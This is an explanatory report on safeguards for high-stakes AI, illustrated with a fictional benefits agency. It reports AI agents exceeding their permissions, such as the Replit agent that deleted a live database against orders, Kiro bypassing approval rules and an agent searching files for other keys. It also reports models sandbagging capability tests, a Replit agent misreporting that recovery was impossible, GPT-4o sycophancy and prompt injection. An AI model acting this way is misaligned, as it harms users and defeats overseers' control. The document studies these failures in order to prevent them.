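# Independent evaluation, incident reporting and manual fallback as safeguards for high-stakes AI deployment

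## High-stakes AI failures and the safeguards against them

A high-stakes deployment is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system where an error can kill someone, harm their health, or deprive them of liberty, a livelihood or an essential service. Hospitals use AI systems to warn staff that a patient is getting worse, robotaxi companies use them to drive cars, public agencies use them to decide benefit claims, and software firms give them access to live databases. Developers remove many faults by testing these systems before release. Other faults appear only in use, so organisations add safeguards that limit how often failures happen, how far they spread and how long the damage lasts.

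### What makes a deployment high-stakes

The stakes of an AI failure depend on the setting as much as on the technology. The same language model can draft a party invitation or a hospital discharge letter, and a wrong date matters far more in the discharge letter. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a rare error can still carry a high risk if the harm would be severe.

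The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists three features of an AI system's setting that affect how severe the outcome would be if people lost control of the system altogether. They are criticality (how important the processes around the system are), access (the channels through which it can affect the world) and permissions (what it may do, such as run code or move money). These features also affect the severity of ordinary failures.

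In public benefits, the claimant's position also matters. *Recital 58*, part of the preamble to the AI Act, observes in the Future of Life Institute's copy that people who apply for essential public assistance typically depend on it and are vulnerable in relation to the authority. They also have no other benefits agency to turn to if something goes wrong.

"High-risk AI system" is a narrower, legal term for systems in the categories that carry the AI Act's strictest duties for permitted uses. Some systems qualify through a list of eight areas, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. According to the legal news site Mondaq, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties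 for systems on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### The benefits agency and the people around it

The running example is an invented benefits agency. Its AI system decides 10,000 claims a week and refuses 3,000, 300 of them wrongly. The agency employs 60 caseworkers, who can each decide 50 claims a week.

The provider is the company that developed and supplies the system, and the deployer is the agency that uses it in its own work. One organisation can be both. Under the AI Act, a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider. There may also be a provider further up the chain if the company built its product on another firm's general-purpose model.

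An evaluator tests or audits the system from outside. An authority is a public body with legal powers over the system, such as the national market surveillance authorities that oversee AI systems under the Act. The affected person is the claimant, who probably never uses the system and has no contract with the company behind it.

The provider knows how the model works, the agency holds the case files, and the claimant knows that the refusal letter has the wrong income on it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) argues that no single actor can see every sign of harm. It cites an analysis of incidents in AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases.

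### Why some failures escape testing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's performance or risks in real use. The gap has several causes, and a larger test closes only part of it.

Testing can miss rare failures that later appear in service, partly because tests include far fewer queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in service process billions a day. If queries 1 to n produce failures independently with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If every query has a 1 in 100,000 probability of failure, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of showing at least one failure, while a million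 queries in service will produce about ten.

Jones and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. They estimate how likely each test query is to trigger a given behaviour, then extrapolate from the worst test queries to the worse ones that a larger deployment would contain. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, and testers must already know which behaviour to look for. It is also hard to find examples of a rare behaviour to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods for finding them and found that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that collects examples by repeated sampling and then trains the model on them, though repeated sampling becomes impractical as a behaviour gets rarer.

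An AI system's performance can also decline after launch as conditions change. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had met their acceptance criteria, and nobody altered the models or their alarm thresholds during the study. One system predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours. Its ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, fell from 0.82 in validation to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Its calibration, meaning the match between predicted and actual risk, worsened sooner and more. The calibration slope, ideally 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. The slope for a sepsis alarm fell similarly, from 0.99 to 0.69.

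This matters because hospitals act on thresholds. If the predicted risks are wrong, too many or too few patients cross the threshold, even if the ranking of patients by risk still looks good. In Kopanitsa's data, the decline was associated more with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory values still pending when the model ran, than with changes in the patients. This association comes from four systems at one organisation and does not prove the cause. Something similar could happen elsewhere. For example, a benefits agency that redesigns its claim form might leave a field its system relies on empty. Checking predictions against outcomes would not give a quick warning, because sepsis outcomes took 3 to 14 days to reach the records and diagnoses in another of the four systems took two to eight weeks.

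Sometimes the conditions are wrong for a model from the first day. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, an older warning system. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts that when outside researchers checked it at one large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. The model itself can also change after testing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) includes the silent update in its classification of failures. In a silent update, an upstream provider alters a model without announcing it, so the agency's test results are for a version it no longer runs.

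The remaining surprises come from users who put systems to untested uses and attackers who look for inputs that nobody tried. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page or a database entry, and the system follows them instead of the user's. A claimant's uploaded document could contain such instructions. These attacks are hard to stop because the defender has little control over outside material.

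Some models also behave differently when tested, which complicates testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The problem is most pressing for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

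### Random errors, systematic errors and unexpected actions

A random error affects one case for no reason that other cases share. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same question can get a sound answer nine times and a bad one the tenth. Jones and colleagues found many queries that sometimes produced a harmful answer, but with a probability below 1%. The number of random errors grows in proportion to the number of cases, and a second, separate check will often catch them.

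A systematic error repeats wherever the same circumstances recur. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. Every recalled vehicle had the fault, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Unlike a single human driver who misreads a closure sign, a fleet that runs the same software can make the same mistake in every city it serves.

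Repairs have the same reach, even when they are inadequate. Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass school buses displaying flashing red lights. The company said it had finished updating the software by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after that. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate.

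An error rate alone doesn't show whether errors are random or systematic. The agency's 300 wrong refusals a week might be unrelated mistakes, or they might all go to people with irregular earnings because the system misreads a certain kind of payslip. In the second case, the system will keep wrongly refusing the same kind of claimant until somebody finds the fault.

Unlike an answer, which a person can still reject, an unexpected action causes harm directly. It is the characteristic failure of AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card. In another, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live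 database despite an explicit order to change nothing. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, cutting off customers who had never dealt with the agent.

Speed makes such failures worse. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. Even someone watching may be unable to stop an agent. When one built on the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails in bulk, repeated commands to stop had no effect.

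Wang and colleagues conclude that which of an agent's actions people can see, stop and undo depends on how the deployer sets it up, and above all on how much it does between human checks. The same model on the same task can therefore fail harmlessly in one organisation and disastrously in another. Their collection contains only failures that became public, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

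### Seven safeguards and their five functions

Better models alone will not make AI reliable enough for high-stakes uses soon. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that no combination of methods yet ensured the reliability that critical domains require, although many kinds of failure had become less likely. It recommends several layers of protection. The table groups seven safeguards by their main function.

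| Function | Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing failure | Secure development | Developers build, supply and update the system so as to prevent or catch attacks, tampering and bad changes. |
| Finding failure | Independent evaluation | People who did not build the system, and do not depend on a favourable result, test or audit it. |
| Finding failure | Incident reporting | Providers and deployers notify an authority of failures that cross a legal threshold. |
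| Containing failure | Bounded permissions | Technical limits restrict what data the system can reach and what it can do without a person's approval. |
| Restoring service | Manual fallback | Staff carry on the work in a prepared way when the system fails or someone switches it off. |
| Putting right the harm | Appeal route | At the affected person's request, someone with authority to change a decision reviews it. |
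| Putting right the harm | Liability | Legal rules determine who must pay for the harm. |

The groups of safeguards overlap slightly. Bounded permissions also prevent some failures outright, since an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it. Incident reports can lead to repairs and to investigations such as the one that followed the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

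A serious incident is an event that meets the legal threshold for reporting, which varies from law to law. Under the AI Act, this means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Act's definition excludes near misses, although they can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt.

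How much each safeguard helps depends on the kind of failure. An appeal can correct a random error in a single claim. If the error is systematic, appeals help only the claimants who file them, and the fault keeps producing refusals until an evaluator or caseworker notices the pattern. Limits on an agent that can wipe a database in nine seconds have to be in place before it acts.

The other safeguards also have to be prepared before a failure. Caseworkers cannot improvise a manual fallback when a system breaks down if they have lost the forms, access or practice they need. The frameworks of the US standards institute NIST and the UN agency UNESCO spread protective work across a system's life cycle, from design through testing, deployment and operation to retirement. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise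 recommends preparing before deployment and keeping the options of human takeover, reduced functionality, rollback and shutdown.

Public institutions are still at an early stage with these safeguards. The same assessment found relatively stable arrangements for constraining permissions and controlling deployment in fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it covered. Such arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses were no more common.

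Several safeguards provide less protection than their number suggests if a single fault can disable them all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, if an agency's caseworkers and appeals office both rely on the software that runs the AI system to open claims, one outage would stop the automated decisions, the manual fallback and the appeals.

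## Limiting what the system is allowed to do

Restricting a system's permissions limits the damage it can do, whether it misunderstands its user or obeys an attacker. This helps even when nobody can predict how the system will fail.

### Grading each action

The organisation begins by listing every action the system could take with the access it has. This list usually includes actions that nobody wants the system to take. A benefits system that can write to the claims database to record decisions may also be able to change bank details and delete files.

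Staff then grade each action by how severe the harm could be, whether they could reverse it and how many people it could affect. On that basis they allow the action, allow it up to a cap, require a person's approval or forbid it. For the benefits agency, the result might look like this:

| Action | Severity | Can the agency reverse it? | People affected | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file for the current claim | Low | Nothing to reverse | One | Allow |
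| Approve a claim | Moderate | Partly, by reclaiming the money | One | Allow up to a set sum |
| Refuse a claim | High | Partly, since back pay does not undo an eviction | One | Require approval |
| Change a rule that applies to all claims | High | Partly | Thousands | Require approval from two people |
| Delete case records or logs | High | Only if a backup works | Thousands | Forbid |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends a similar exercise, grading actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to judge in advance because the failures that escape testing are often rare, so a low estimate is a weak reason to loosen a limit on an action that could do serious harm. The agencies also want the system's designers or operators,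 never the agent itself, to decide when an action needs approval.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on preparation as well as on the action itself. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. An organisation should therefore count deletion as reversible only after its staff have successfully restored the data in a trial.

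The grading also goes out of date. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

### Building limits that hold

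Least privilege means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent with more access than it needs. It installs software updates but can write to any file on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. If it could write only to the software folders, it could not clean up the logs, no matter who asked. At the benefits agency, a system that can open only the current claim cannot leak other claimants' files, even if an uploaded document contains hidden instructions to leak them.

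Separate credentials give each agent its own identity and access keys, so it does not use an engineer's. Staff can then cut off one agent without locking anyone else out, and the logs show which actions were the agent's. Keys that expire at the end of a job are safer still. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a coding agent that got a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other keys it could use.

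Caps limit the harm from actions that are acceptable in small numbers. A spending limit of $10 would have stopped the agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31. The cap should cover the total as well as each payment, or an agent could split a large sum into small ones. Rate limits restrict how many actions a system can take in a given period. The benefits agency handles about 2,000 claims in a working day and refuses about 600. A limit of 700 refusals a day would stop the system about a third of the way through the day if a sudden fault made it refuse every claim. It would not prevent the usual 300 wrong refusals a week, because they are part of the normal total.

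Sardana (2026), in *Mission-Critical AI*, recommends that systems automatically reduce their autonomy or return control to people when the model's confidence drops. This is sensible where confidence scores are reliable, but the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed became less well calibrated over time. A fixed cap on permissions doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

Developers can also have the agent work on a test copy of the live data. The copy protects the original only if the agent cannot access the original, since an agent with access to both may confuse them. The copy also should not expose real people's records. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, advises operators to avoid exposing live data in test environments.

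All these limits need to be enforced outside the model. A model may misread an instruction such as "do not delete anything" or give it too little weight. An access control is separate software that rejects a delete command regardless of the model's reasoning.

A second model can limit what an agent does by checking its actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project, because users can review those edits. In auto mode, a separate model checks riskier actions before they run. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Its default rules block attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions.

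In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the checker missed 17%. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A checker like this suits actions that are sometimes acceptable, but withholding access is safer for actions the system should never take.

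### Replit and Kiro

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database. It had instructions not to act without human approval, but its access allowed it to do so anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, which suggests that people should check the damage themselves before accepting an agent's account of it.

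Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote in a post that NDTV reproduced that it "should never be possible". He said the company had begun to separate development and live databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". Replit also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss changes but not make them. Both changes replace an instruction with a technical limit.

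The cause of the Amazon outage is disputed. According to Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, the Financial Times reported on 20 February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes in mid-December 2025. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

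Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

Accounts of the controls differ too. The incident records that Wang and colleagues analysed describe an agent that bypassed a two-person approval rule, while The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays that Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the incidents. Amazon has an interest in defending its product, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Still, both sides describe a tool with more access than it should have had. Amazon's explanation does not rule out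 a role for the AI, since the access settings made the deletion possible but, by the newspaper's account, Kiro chose to delete.

### Three settings for the benefits agency

Suppose first that the agency lets its system decide every claim. Routine decisions take no caseworker time, so all 60 caseworkers can handle appeals and unusual cases. But the 300 wrong refusals the system makes each week all go out, which is about 15,600 a year. Caps can stop a sudden surge in refusals, but no limit on the system's permissions prevents the steady errors while it still decides every claim.

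The agency could instead let the system approve claims alone and have a person decide every case it would refuse. There would be 3,000 such cases a week, and 60 caseworkers who can each decide 50 would have no spare capacity for appeals, sick leave or an outage. In a 40-hour week, each case would get 48 minutes. At best, the caseworkers would prevent all 300 wrong refusals. Wrong approvals would still go out, and the agency may later demand money back from people who have spent it.

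If the system only recommends, people decide all 10,000 claims and can also catch wrong approvals, but this would take 200 caseworkers. With 60, either the backlog grows by 7,000 claims a week or the time for each claim falls to about 14 minutes. A long delay can harm a claimant as much as a wrong refusal, and caseworkers in a hurry are likely to accept whatever the system recommends.

With its present staff, the agency does best to have people decide refusals, because errors there do the most harm to claimants. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so if the system were an agent, their advice would keep it out of all benefit decisions.

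### Whether people read what they approve

An approval step is useful only if the approver would notice a bad request. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that relying on someone who only confirms what a machine proposes is a "design failure". When people have almost nothing to do, their attention fades, and so do the skills they need to spot a mistake.

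Dickerson's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It stopped so often with obscure error messages that operators got used to pressing P to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal, before investigators found serious flaws in the software. In one case the operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave an overdose each time.

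Recent data from coding agents supports the objection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Most requests are harmless, so this figure proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

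The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring their approval as well would have made almost no difference.

Anthropic sells the product that these results favour. The testers also had no live project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people responsible for a real system. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

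Approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many requests, explains some of the testers' poor results. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even the early rate was low, so asking less often would not be enough. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, may also have contributed, and some testers may not have understood the command. The published results do not separate these causes.

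Frequent permission requests also lead people to remove the safeguard. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking before running shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

The usual reply is to ask people to approve fewer, more important decisions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This suggests that people engage when they have a real choice to make. It doesn't show that they catch dangers, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design.

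For the benefits agency, how caseworkers review refusals matters more than whether they review them. A caseworker with ten refusals a day has time to decide each from the evidence in the file. If the screen shows a finished refusal letter and a confirm button, caseworkers could end up confirming refusals without checking the evidence. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would catch about 41 of the 300 wrong refusals, and the reviews would occupy the agency's entire staff. That rate comes from reviews of shell commands, so the rate for benefit claims could be much higher or lower. The agency can measure it by adding known wrong refusals to the queue and counting how many the caseworkers catch.

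It can also shorten the queue. If 600 of the weekly refusals are duplicate claims that a simple rule can identify, the system could close those without a caseworker. That would free 12 caseworkers to spend longer on difficult cases or handle appeals.

### Bounded autonomy in critical infrastructure

Some decisions in power grids and waterworks cannot wait for approval. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match human oversight to the task. They accept full automation for balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, as long as the system stays within preset safety limits. For predictive maintenance, the system acts while a person watches and can override it. When the system restores service after a failure, a person must approve each high-impact action first, because a mistake could cause major harm. In a crisis that the system's training did not cover, people set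 the goals and limits, and the system works only within them.

The power to override an action is a weaker safeguard than a duty to approve it first, because an override works only if the operator notices the problem in time. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences physical controls, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

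Load balancing can still be automatic if a narrow controller does it within fixed limits. The agencies note that small predictive models already run on some equipment controllers, while language models typically belong in the business network. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system but the system has no persistent connection back into the plant. A maintenance model with read-only access can then warn that a generator is likely to fail but cannot shut it down.

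## Developing the system securely and controlling changes

Limits on a system's permissions work only while nobody tampers with the software that enforces them. Staff also choose those limits for the system they tested, and later changes to the system can make the limits wrong. Secure development deals with both problems.

### From the threat model to the logs

Secure development starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, what they would want and how they would get in. At the benefits agency, a claimant might hide instructions for the AI in an uploaded payslip, or a criminal might steal a caseworker's login to redirect payments. For each attack, the team writes down what would stop it and how staff would notice it.

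CISA and its partners point teams to ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents, sorted by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. A threat model needs regular updates, partly because new attacks often appear first in research papers that security staff may not read. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), makes this point about prompt injection.

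Next, the team records where the system's parts came from. Software suppliers can already provide a "bill of materials" that lists a product's components, and an AI system needs the same for its models and training data. Megas and colleagues recommend recording each dataset's origin, the conditions on its use and any changes made during training. If a file no longer matches its record, someone may have poisoned the data by planting examples that change how the model behaves.

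A deployer that buys its system cannot see most of this, so it has to use the contract to request the information. CISA and its partners advise operators to find out which AI features a product contains, where its models run and whether the operator can switch those features off. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, which goes further than the usual notices about security flaws.

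The team then protects the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the provider's safeguards and search for weaknesses undisturbed. An intruder who alters them can change decisions without touching the program code. Megas and colleagues consider a model as sensitive as its training data and the data it can access in use. If the agency trained its system on claimants' files, it should guard the weights as closely as the files. Before loading a model, the agency's software can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the supplier recorded. Passwords and access keys belong in a separate secure store, because an agent that can read a configuration file can also use any key inside it.

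Testing against prompt injection means hiding instructions in every kind of material the system reads. For the agency, that could be white text on a white payslip or a comment inside a PDF. Testers should record whether the model followed the hidden instructions and, separately, whether the access controls blocked the resulting action. For actions with severe consequences, the access control result matters more because no model resists every attack.

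A test in which every attack fails is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 failures in a row do not rule out a success rate of nearly 1%, and testers learn little from them about attacks they did not think of. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security.

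Monitoring depends on logs. CISA and its partners recommend recording the time, inputs and outputs of AI decisions under an identity clearly distinct from those of human users and ordinary machines. Megas and colleagues also recommend recording the settings in force for each decision, such as detection thresholds. The system should be able to add entries but never edit or delete them. This is easiest to ensure if the log is kept on a separate machine with its own administrators. If the agency also logs the model version, it can later find every claim that a faulty version handled. These logs contain claimants' personal details, so they need protection too.

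### Releasing in stages and going back

CISA and its partners advise operators to test an AI system on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in live use. The benefits agency could add a trial in which the new version processes real claims in the background while the agency keeps using the old version's results. Staff would investigate every claim on which the results differ. The agency would then use the new version for a small share of live claims.

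That share has to be large enough to reveal a fault. The agency's system wrongly refuses 3% of claims, but suppose an update doubles this to 6%. Among 100 claims in the first week, staff should expect six wrong refusals instead of three, but the old version would produce six or more by chance about one week in twelve. Among 1,000 claims, they should expect 60 instead of 30, a gap that chance would almost never produce. If caseworkers decide every refusal, the agency can estimate the number of wrong refusals by counting how many of the system's proposed refusals they reject, provided they read the files.

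If the new version fails, staff return to an earlier one, which is called a rollback. Megas and colleagues recommend keeping protected, regularly tested backups of validated model versions, clean training data and configuration files. The configuration matters because the same model can make different decisions with another prompt or threshold.

They also warn that the earlier version may have the same flaw, and that it may be hard to build a version without it. If a new prompt injection works on both versions, a rollback won't stop it, and the agency would have to restrict the system further or have people do the work. For this reason, CISA and its partners want operators to set thresholds in advance for reverting to non-AI systems.

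### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can change an agency's AI system without telling the agency, even if the agency changes none of its own software. The supplier might replace a model that the agency uses over the internet, alter a safety filter, or change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. Megas and colleagues warn that even small changes may bring risks that nobody can know beforehand. Often the only way to learn the effect of a change is to make it and test the result.

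Version pinning gives the deployer time to do this. The deployer's software requests one fixed version of the model instead of the latest, and the contract states how long the supplier will keep that version available. Pinning only postpones changes, because suppliers eventually retire old models. An old version may also remain open to attacks that a newer one resists. A pinned model may still sit behind a filter that the supplier updates freely, so the deployer should repeat its tests on a schedule even if nobody has announced a change.

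Regression tests run the same cases before and after a change to see what got worse. The agency might keep 1,000 past claims, including many unusual ones, for which experienced caseworkers have established the correct outcomes. Staff should check each outcome that changed as well as the overall error rate. An update that corrects 40 old errors and introduces 40 new ones leaves the error rate the same, but all the new errors could fall on people with irregular earnings. If the model's answers vary by chance, staff should also run each case several times.

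Re-approval triggers are events after which a named person must approve the system again before it handles live claims. They should include a new model version, a changed prompt, a new data source, wider permissions and a poor regression result. Correcting a spelling mistake on a caseworker's screen should not require re-approval, because too long a list of triggers would cause approval fatigue.

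### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek authorisation for planned changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan, which is part of its original application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. Without a plan, manufacturers need a separate authorisation for each significant change, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. This is slow for software that its makers expect to improve often. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) reports that the FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

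The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new marketing submission for each one.

Suppose the maker of a sepsis alarm expects its calibration to slip, as happened in the hospitals that Kopanitsa studied. An invented plan could work like this:

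1. The maker states that it will recalibrate the predicted risks with recent patient records. The alarm's inputs and purpose will stay the same.
2. It describes which records it will use and how it will test the result on other patients. The calibration slope must be between 0.9 and 1.1, and the alarm must rank patients by risk at least as well as before. One hospital gets the update first and keeps the old version ready.
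3. It assesses what could go wrong. For example, a correction that suits most patients might make the alarm miss more cases in a small group, so the maker will check such groups separately.

The maker can release the update if the new slope is 1.04 and the other tests go well, but not if the slope is 0.85. Extending the alarm to children would be outside the plan, so the FDA's ordinary rules for changes would apply.

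The main advantage of such a plan is that the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before it has an update it wants to release. But the FDA reviews the plan only once, and afterwards the manufacturer judges its own test results. A manufacturer that builds on another company's model cannot plan for changes it doesn't know about, so it also needs to pin the model's version. The benefits agency could write a similar plan for routine updates and have its re-approval triggers cover all other changes.

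### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, shows how a bad change can pass several checks. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

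OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally gave good results, as did an A/B test with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy either. The company chose to trust the positive results and launched the new version.

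The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured success partly by the same kind of ratings that had helped to train the model. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the test. The testers' unease did not depend on those ratings and deserved more weight, as OpenAI later acknowledged.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored the model over the next two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Having an earlier version to restore made recovery fairly quick, but a slower release might have exposed the fault before everyone had the update.

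Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which had lacked them, promised to value hands-on testing more and planned an optional early trial for some releases. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and said it would now announce subtle changes too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models already had an entire section against sycophancy.

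### Current guidance and the duty to report exploited flaws

Most guidance on secure AI development is voluntary, and some of it is unfinished. NIST completed its secure development practices for generative AI (SP 800-218A) in July 2024, adding tasks specific to AI models to the general practices in its *Secure Software Development Framework*. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft update of the general framework.

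The Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues ranks security measures for AI by priority. It gives the highest priority to tracking configuration settings and keeping logs, and a middle priority to backups. The comment period for the draft closed in January 2026, and NIST is still reviewing the comments. The project is now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI means "super intelligence".

The guidance from CISA and its partners, which NSA (2025) announced on 3 December, applies to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It covers each stage from secure design through procurement or development to deployment and maintenance. The agencies caution that current international standards for AI mostly suit office computing, so a power company cannot assume that a product meeting them is fit for its plant.

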